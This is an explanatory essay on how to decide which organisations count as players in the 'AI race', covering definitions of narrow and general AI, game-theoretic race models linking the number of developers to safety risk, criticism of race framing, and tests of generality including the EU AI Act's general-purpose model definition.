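# Mapping the AI race: deciding which developers of narrow and general AI count

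## What it means to map the actors in AI development

An actor map lists the organisations and states whose decisions could affect how AI develops, along with the facts its user needs about them, such as where they are, how large they are, what they want to build and how much they do about safety. Anyone who speaks of an "AI race" relies on such a map, though usually an unwritten one. A legislator who wants the companies in the race to report accidents has to name them or write a rule that identifies them. A forecaster needs a list of entrants to give odds on who will build human-level AI first.

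Those lists can differ widely. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 projects working to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can reason across many domains as people do. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, that were trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Only DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook (now Meta) are on both lists.

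Some of this gap reflects the passage of time, since Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral and xAI are among the 12 and did not exist in 2020. But Huawei, NVIDIA and ByteDance did exist then and were not among the 72. The 72 also included a transhumanist project on GitHub and a computer model of human cognition from Carnegie Mellon University, which no search for enormous models would find. Fitzgerald and colleagues were looking for anyone trying to build a particular kind of AI, while Epoch AI was looking for developers that had already used a certain amount of computation. Both counts can be right, but a reader who takes either as "the number of players in the AI race" is unknowingly choosing one definition of a player.

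### The vocabulary

A narrow system performs one task or a small family of tasks. Fitzgerald and colleagues give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could beat Garry Kasparov at chess and perhaps at multiplication, but at nothing else. A general system, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, performs a wide range of distinct tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tried GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models on its own real work in November 2026, which Deep Blue could not have done. Generality comes in degrees and is separate from strength. Deep Blue was superb at chess despite being narrow, and a general system can be mediocre.

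Definitions start to differ with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fitzgerald and colleagues used the term for AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, without specifying how well. A stricter definition, probably more common now, requires AI to match people across most cognitive tasks. In September 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era". Language models had already met the looser definition for years, but checking OpenAI's claim against the stricter one requires comparing the model with people across those tasks. A claim about who is building AGI is therefore of little use unless its author states which definition applies.

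Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The best example is the product that Safe Superintelligence plans to build. The company, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, describes itself in a joint announcement with NVIDIA (2026) as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Deep Blue far surpassed most people at chess, but it does not qualify because chess is only one task.

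A foundation model is trained on broad data so that its developer or anyone else can adapt it to many uses. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has many variants and adapted versions, and Epoch AI counts the whole family as a single model.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a language model there is a standard estimate:

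training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model, which is where the 6 comes from. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, so Epoch AI used the hardware and the length of the training run to estimate 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

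A frontier model is one of the most capable, or most compute-intensive, models of its time. Epoch AI defines it more exactly as a model that was among the top five by training compute on the day it came out. GPT-4 qualifies easily, because it was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, more than thirty models had passed that mark. The first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, with roughly 22 times the training compute of GPT-4. GPT-4 is still a frontier model under Epoch AI's definition, which depends only on a model's rank at release, though people in 2026 would generally not call it one. If the definition used a fixed compute threshold instead, the number of frontier models could only grow.

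### Why the line was once easy to draw

In the days of chess programs and speech recognisers, it was easy to sort AI systems into narrow and general. A chess program represented a board and searched through moves, and a speech recogniser turned sound into text. Each system's design fixed what it could do, so a one-sentence description was enough to classify both the system and its maker. A firm that sold dictation software was not in a race to build anything general. The people who wanted to build AGI formed a small community with its own society, journal and conference series, and Fitzgerald and colleagues could find many of them by reading the conference proceedings.

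By late 2026, a single model can write software, prove theorems and design proteins. Its developers cannot tell from its design everything it can do, so they have to test it. Such models are also used in fields that once relied on specialised tools. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model, nearly the share that acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure. The same laboratories now use both, though a biologist may thank a language model for help with code or prose and AlphaFold for the science itself.

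Specialised systems have also been getting broader. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules, but Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, found that structures alone were not enough. Its newer "drug design engine" is meant to predict a wide range of biochemical properties together, including for molecules unlike any in the training data. This makes it broader than Deep Blue, which only played chess, though most people would still call it narrow because it can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract. A test that puts both systems in a single "narrow" category misses this difference.

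### Two workshops in 2017

GoodAI, a Prague company led by the computer-game entrepreneur Marek Rosa, was responsible for two workshops in 2017 that explicitly addressed who was in the race. The company had a stake in the answer because it was trying to build general AI itself, and it is one of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey.

*Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) describes the Prague workshop of 29 May. Most of the six participants came from GoodAI or the AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI had founded. They used roadmaps to explore how to keep research on general AI from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy sooner. One roadmap showed a series of situations down the page, with the most relevant actors, actions and risks beside each. Another, which GoodAI had prepared beforehand, began when a hypothetical company, C1, had built the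 first AGI, and branched according to the decisions that C1 and other actors might then make.

Such a diagram is hard to draw without deciding who belongs on it. The group compiled a list of actors that they called extensive but not exhaustive. They also noticed that actors will expect general AI at different dates, and that people who think it is far off may misjudge the danger of a rogue actor deploying an unsafe system.

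Fourteen people, including researchers from Cambridge, Peking University and the University of Tokyo, attended the Tokyo workshop on 13 October at the office of Araya, a Japanese AI company. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership give its two aims as "better understanding and mapping the AI race" and designing a public competition for ideas on avoiding the race's dangers. The participants asked who was missing from the discussion and which research centres, governments, intergovernmental organisations, companies "and even unknown players" would matter most. They expected militaries and big companies to be involved whether or not anybody wanted them to shape the future. They also counted future generations as stakeholders, which is reasonable, but people not yet born make no decisions and so cannot be mapped as actors.

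The goal of the race broadened from general AI at the Prague meeting to "transformative AI" at the Tokyo meeting. Transformative AI could be AGI or sufficiently powerful specialised systems, and the Tokyo participants sketched three paths its development might take. With this broader goal, the map can include companies that have no interest in building general AI. Rosa and colleagues were cautious about the change. They thought ordinary progress in narrow AI was unlikely to set off a winner-takes-all race, but they did not want to rule out specialised systems that could.

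How much the unknown players matter depends on whether AGI takes a large, well-funded project with heavy infrastructure or a few key insights, which could come from a small group, as Google's search engine did. The workshop recorded both assumptions. An analyst can find nearly every serious contender by tracking chips and funding if AGI takes a large project, but no list will ever be complete if a few insights are enough. Events since 2017 favour the first assumption, though the evidence is mixed. Safe Superintelligence, a small team doing research in secret, looks like a bet on insight. But *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company took money from NVIDIA to multiply its computing power tenfold within a year, because it had decided that its research was worth scaling.

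### Eight test cases

A rule that puts Google DeepMind on the map is easy to write. The trouble starts with organisations that are further from the centre, so it helps to try any rule on the same mixed group of eight. This is what they do as of late 2026:

- Google DeepMind, with headquarters in London, is Google's main AI laboratory and trains the Gemini family of general models.
- DeepSeek is a Chinese company that trains large language models and publishes their weights, the numbers that other people need in order to run them.
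- Mistral, in Paris, also trains general language models, and it is the only company from the European Union among the 12 developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list.
- Safe Superintelligence does research and sells nothing. FutureSearch (2026) found that it had released no model, product or paper by 14 November 2026, although Dina gives its valuation as $32 billion.
- Isomorphic Labs came out of Google DeepMind in 2021 to make a business of AlphaFold, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). Isomorphic Labs is spending the new money on its drug design engine and on moving its drug programmes towards the clinic.
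- Waymo, which like Isomorphic Labs belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities.
- NVIDIA designs the chips on which most large developers train their models. It also invests in its customers, including Safe Superintelligence and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and it trains models of its own, one of them large enough for Epoch AI's list.
- Palantir sells software with which armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies pull their data together and act on it. The language models inside that software come mostly from other firms.

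### The decisions, in order

Making a map, or judging someone else's, takes six steps. Their order matters because each choice constrains the ones after it. The map's purpose should come before the list of actors, but people often start with a ready-made list and work out its purpose afterwards.

1. Settle the purpose. A map for a law on accident reporting and a map for a forecast of who reaches AGI first may need different names. Without a purpose there is also no telling what an error would be. A wrong inclusion is an actor that does not matter for the purpose, and a wrong omission is an actor that does matter and is missing.
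2. Choose a test of generality, if the purpose turns on it. Waymo's software has to recognise pedestrians, predict what other drivers will do and plan a route. Somebody must decide whether that is one task or several.
3. Fix the inclusion rule. Safe Superintelligence is an obvious entry if the rule goes by declared aims, and absent if the rule goes by released models.
4. Decide what to count as one actor. Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Waymo share a parent company, so the eight organisations above have only six owners at the top.
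5. Write down the exceptions. NVIDIA may belong on a map for the chips it sells, even under a rule that its own models would fail, and a narrow system may be powerful enough to earn its owner a place.
6. Put the map to use, and go back if the result is absurd. A legislature that copied the 72 projects of 2020 into a statute on powerful AI would bind a cognitive-modelling project at Carnegie Mellon and miss Anthropic and xAI altogether.

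## Deciding what the map is for, and why the number of actors matters

Which AI developers belong on a list depends on what the list is for. Carnegie Mellon's cognitive-modelling project was a sensible entry in a survey of people trying to build AGI, but it would make no sense on a list of companies to regulate. Such lists are commonly used to forecast who will reach AGI first, choose whom to regulate, choose whom to invite to a negotiation, or judge how hard competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety.

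A forecaster wants the map to include every developer with a real chance of building general AI first. Of the eight test cases, that includes Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence, but not Waymo or Palantir. Missing a few long shots does little harm, because the forecaster can add an entry for "someone else" and give it a probability.

A regulator needs to identify the actors that could cause the harm in question and are within the law's reach. A company's place in the AI race has little bearing on whether it meets these criteria. Waymo's taxis, for example, would need safety rules even if nobody were trying to build AGI. A list of company names is also a poor basis for a statute, which has to describe its targets in terms that also cover companies that don't exist yet.

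For a negotiation, the convener needs the parties whose consent would make an agreement work and those whose refusal would wreck it. Some of them may not be in the race at all. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. The list includes NVIDIA, whose main business is chips, but no Chinese or European company. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson argues that nobody can control the competition among American companies without first getting an agreement between the United States and China. On that view, the two essential parties are governments, which a list of model developers would leave out.

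Judging the pressure on safety is harder, because it depends on how the actors affect one another. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the basic mechanism. A company that spends less on safety can move faster, which improves its expected ranking and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to spend less too. In the worst case, this continues until even the winner barely benefits. More competitors would probably make this worse, but we need a model to work out how much worse, and whether every competitor counts equally.

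### A race between n teams

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. It has five rules:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
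3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

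A team gains only one point by dropping every safety precaution, so μ measures how much capability counts compared with recklessness. With μ = 4, the capability gap between two teams can be up to four times what either could gain by abandoning safety.

Now suppose that everybody knows everybody's capability, and that the best team leads the second-best by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can accept defeat. The leader's AI then works with probability s, and that success is worth 1 − e to the loser, so accepting defeat is worth (1 − e)s. Alternatively, the second team can overtake, but to make up the lead it has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and that is also its payoff from winning. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if

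s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to challenge it. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses min(1, Δ/e). When e = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses safety 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster, and a leader with a lead of 1 or more takes every precaution.

The number of teams does not appear in that result. It comes in only because more draws from the same range tend to land closer together at the top. With n teams, the probability that the lead is larger than Δ is (1 − Δ/μ)ⁿ. Averaging the leader's safety over all possible leads gives, as long as μ is at least e,

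average safety = μ/(e(n+1)) × [1 − (1 − e/μ)ⁿ⁺¹].

When μ = 4 and e = 1, the formula for two teams gives 4/3 × (1 − 0.75³), or about 0.77, so the chance of disaster is 0.23. That chance rises to about 0.50 for six teams and 0.95 for 72 teams, the number of AGI projects in the 2020 survey.

That last figure shouldn't be used, because the formula draws every team's capability from the same range, which gives a hobbyist's GitHub project the same chance of leading the world as Google DeepMind. Suppose instead that six large projects have capabilities between 0 and 4 and the other 66 have capabilities between 0 and 0.5. For one of the 66 to reach the top two, at least five of the six large projects would have to fall below 0.5, which happens about once in six thousand races. The chance of disaster is then still 0.50, the same as with the six large projects alone.

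A single strong newcomer, however, can greatly increase the risk of disaster. If the leader is at 3.5 and the next team is at 2.5, the lead is 1 and the leader takes every precaution. Adding a team at 3.4 shrinks the lead to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90%. Anyone judging the pressure on safety should therefore focus much less on how many developers there are than on which ones are close to the leader. DeepSeek and Mistral matter to the extent that they are near the leader. Safe Superintelligence is hard to place because it publishes nothing that outsiders could use to estimate the gap.

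### When capabilities are hidden

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams with less information, including the case where no team knows any team's capability, even its own. This is plausible because an organisation can know its budget and staff well without knowing how hard the problem is. If such a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. The drawback is a slightly riskier AI in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). If that value is more than 1, the team takes every precaution.

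In the other version each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's. It then chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so only weak teams take risks. With μ = 4 and e = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
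| 72 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Ignorance is safest in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds throughout the model, a result they called surprising. Private knowledge is safer than public knowledge at e = 1, but public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

More teams can reduce the danger, but only when each team knows its own capability and not the others'. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The winner is risky only if it is weak, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that all of them are weak.

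Enmity matters about as much as the number of teams. With six fully informed teams, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 0.50 to 0.31, roughly as much as reducing the number of teams to three would. Armstrong and colleagues recommended lowering enmity by building trust or sharing technology, and also encouraging teams to merge. A map for this purpose should therefore record who would mind losing to whom, as well as the teams' names.

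### Later models

Two of the rules are rather extreme: the tiniest advantage in score wins the race for certain, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager pointed this out in a 2022 draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whose final version came out in 2024, and relaxed both rules in a model with two competitors.

When a small lead improves a team's odds but doesn't guarantee a win, publishing capabilities has two opposite effects. Teams that learn they are far apart relax, while teams that learn they are close cut corners. Emery and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are nearly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge. Real AI development looks more like developers copying and repeatedly overtaking each other than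 a race with a single close finish, so the case for keeping everyone ignorant is weak.

The other change matters more for deciding whom to list. If a loser's AI can also cause a disaster, the danger grows with the share of overall safety that depends on the losers. Teams that are behind cut the most corners, and every team can rely on the care that others take. The 66 small projects that made no difference above would then belong on the map, if they could build something dangerous without winning.

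In the race to build the first nuclear bomb, which Emery and colleagues use as an illustration, beliefs about a rival mattered as well as the rival's real position. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. The American government pressed on, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. A map of the pressure on safety should therefore include any actor that the leading developers believe to be close, even if they are wrong.

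In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited money and chips between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

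In the same model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Counting companies and counting chips can therefore give opposite impressions of the danger.

Gan modelled the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory in the model decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. The model's chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with either four or five, because four laboratories already devote as much as they can to capability research. Gan took the 75% as an assumption from a forecasting group's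 scenario, so the way risk changes with the number of laboratories is more informative than the individual percentages.

Those figures also depend on the assumption that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many laboratories share it. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, part of the result reverses. The incentive to race peaks at three laboratories, so each may slow down as more join. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

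The number of laboratories would not matter if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall well short of this, because they come late and leave some research private. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### Whether a small group can stop more easily

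A map with few developers appeals to anyone hoping for an agreement. Gan's model gives one reason for optimism about small groups. Each of N laboratories counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed creates, so a laboratory has more reason to hold back when it has one rival than when it has many.

Gan also worked out how rivals respond when one of N equally fast laboratories slows down a little. They slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what a laboratory is worth without the prize. Below that threshold, they speed up. The threshold is zero with two laboratories, so any prize is enough, but it is 3 with three laboratories and 24 with six. A small unilateral slowdown is therefore much more promising between two companies than among six.

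Even a drastic cut by one laboratory would reduce the risk much less than a shared rule. If one of three laboratories cut its capability research to the level that all three would choose together, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, whereas a rule binding all three would lower it to 6%.

Other models suggest that trust and visibility matter as much as size. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop for good. When further development is risky enough compared with its profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would rather keep going whatever the other did. If both firms are rational, know this about each other, and see immediately when the other stops, they do stop. If they find out too slowly,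 both may race until disaster strikes, and if each has too little trust in the other's rationality, they always do. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for stopping extends to more than two firms. However, each extra firm is another that the rest have to watch and trust.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can speed up and slow down repeatedly while safety research advances at a steady rate. Two firms always race when the risk is low, may race or hold back when it is moderate, and hold back when it is high. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide what they have built until they release it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. Because these models disagree about whether a large enough risk leads to restraint, it would be rash to infer from a short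 list of actors that they will cooperate.

Experimental evidence from real people does not strengthen the case for small groups either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Players often chose Unsafe in all three versions, and they were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

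In an unplanned analysis, the most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Being behind made Unsafe choices more likely, but whether this result was statistically significant depended on whether the analysis accounted for first-round choices. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment is little evidence of how people would treat a shared catastrophe. It does show that even two players, the smallest possible group, can easily become reckless.

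### The objection to calling it a race

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) questioned whether people should describe AI development that way. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of saying that one is under way, and argued that the talk alone might encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They suggested looking for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. If they are right, publishing a chart of "the players in the AI race" could do some harm even if every name on it is correct.

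A more recent version of the criticism is that the idea of a race benefits companies that would rather not be regulated, whatever China's government is aiming at. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, used the prospect of Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety regulation.

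But a convenient story can still be true, and heads of the leading laboratories have described the pressure in ways that don't obviously serve their interests. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements are weak evidence, since neither man had to stop anything, but one would expect them more from people who feel trapped in a competition than from people who had invented one.

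The race among companies may also be real while the one between governments is exaggerated, or the other way round. A map that ranks firms and states together hides that possibility.

Others accept that the competition exists but think it is unwise to join. The usual argument for racing is that the competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which building AGI as fast as possible is the best choice whatever the rival does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply that supporters of racing may overrate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy. Secrecy also makes the race harder to map, because it hides the gap between the leaders, which is what mapmakers most need to know.

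Much of this dispute is about the size of e, which measures how much each team minds a rival winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if nobody minds who wins, the leader takes every precaution whether there are two teams or 72. Critics of race talk fear that it raises e by leading developers and governments to see a rival's success as a disaster. Their opponents think that commercial prizes and military fears would keep e high whatever anyone called the competition. The two sides could therefore agree on which organisations to list and still disagree about how dangerous the competition between those organisations is.

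## Testing whether a system is narrow or general

To list the developers of general AI, we have to be able to tell a general system from a narrow one. Deep Blue and GPT-6 Astra are easy to classify. Isomorphic Labs' drug design engine and Waymo's driving software are harder, because each does several related tasks. Researchers have been proposing tests for almost twenty years, and the European Union has put a definition into law.

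### Goals across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As an example, they said that Kasparov would still play well if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

They then turned the definition into a number. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing "one" is the best strategy with fair coins, but an intelligent player would notice biased coins and change the guess. If no environment can pay a total reward of more than 1, the agent's score is

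intelligence = sum of 2⁻ᴷ × V over all environments that a computer could simulate.

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments because they wanted to reward agents for preferring the simplest explanation that fits the agents' observations.

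Deep Blue would score almost zero on this measure, as it should on a test of breadth. But nobody can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program that describes each one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the measure is theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The weights would also be awkward for mapping AI developers. A program that describes San Francisco traffic would be enormous, so driving there would count for almost nothing compared with guessing coin tosses.

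The AI researcher Ben Goertzel preferred the "ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", which *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) describes as a more pragmatic version. It is closer to what most people mean by general AI, but somebody has to decide what counts as complex. A complex environment also isn't necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter's example is an intricate environment that gives the agent the full reward whatever it does.

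A rougher but easier test is whether people have to reprogram or reconfigure a system after even a small change of context. Narrow systems typically need this, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). For Waymo, the test would be how much engineering it takes to start in a new city, or to drive a lorry instead of a car.

### A grid of breadth against performance

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, published *Levels of AGI* in 2023. It separated how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, summarises the upper levels of performance. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level comes in a narrow and a general version.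 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

In the grid, a system's generality depended on the standard of performance. A language model that does a thousand tasks at a beginner's level but only fifty at an expert's is much more general by the beginner's standard.

The grid is hard to keep up to date, however, because it calls for "a wide range" of tasks without specifying which ones. The writer Benjamin Todd noted in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the paper's 2025 update put the best general systems only at "Emerging", the level below Competent. That rating predates GPT-6, and two people revising it could easily choose different tasks and reach different ratings.

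According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected that the grid treats generality as a yes-or-no matter. They proposed five levels instead, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) added only a "Broad" column between narrow and general, for systems that handle diverse, complex tasks in several domains. Isomorphic Labs' engine would probably stay in the narrow column because all its tasks are biochemical, but a five-level scale could place it above Deep Blue.

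### Scoring a system on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with the kinds of test that psychologists use on people, rather than with an open-ended list of tasks. The tests cover ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. One task is to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and another is to recall what somebody discussed the day before. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

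| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning improved the most, although AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* also emphasises GPT-5's support for images and audio, its mathematics and its ability to process much longer texts. Neither model could store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that developers work around such gaps with "capability contortions", such as putting a whole project into the model's input because the model can't retain it from one day to the next.

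Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 is well out of date as an estimate of the best models' score. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, with software that let it act as an agent, would do better, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100.

The total can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia, and they recommended reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strengths hide a complete failure. A geometric mean is the obvious alternative, but it multiplies the scores before taking a root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4, GPT-5 and Deep Blue would all score zero.

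*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this approach for stating exactly which people it compares machines with. It also says the approach leaves unclear whether a system must be able to act on its own or only has to answer when prompted.

The larger problem for a mapmaker is that the test doesn't distinguish between narrow systems. A chess program or a protein-structure predictor can't read the questions, so both would score about zero. Waymo's software might earn a few points for vision and reaction time, but Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills. Their test is useful for judging how close a language model is to AGI, but much less useful for deciding whether a specialised developer belongs on the map.

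### The European Union's test

A regulator needs something that a company can check for itself, including a company whose model is nowhere near AGI. Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as follows:

- The model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".
- Developers can build it into a variety of other systems or applications.
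- It makes no difference how the model reaches the market.
- The definition includes models that learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, but does not require that method. Self-supervision means learning to predict parts of the training data, such as the next word, without labels written by people.
- A model doesn't count while its developer uses it only for research, development or prototyping before release.

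The definition does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) called a precise list of tasks unfeasible and offered an "indicative criterion" instead. Under this criterion, a model should count as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language (speech or text, including computer code), images from text, or video from text.

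The Commission chose training compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines a model's size and its training data in one number. It gave special weight to language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It also acknowledged that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", so a model that meets the criterion isn't general-purpose if it can do only a few things, and an unusually broad model counts as general-purpose even if it falls short. The Commission's guidelines show how it will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A much higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, brings extra duties.

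The Commission's examples show how the test works. The "no" answers in the last column rest on the Commission's assumption that the model can do only the tasks described.

| Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Does the criterion point to general-purpose? | Is the model general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on a broad range of writing | 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely yes |
| Text model with a limited range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
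| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Filling in damaged parts of images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
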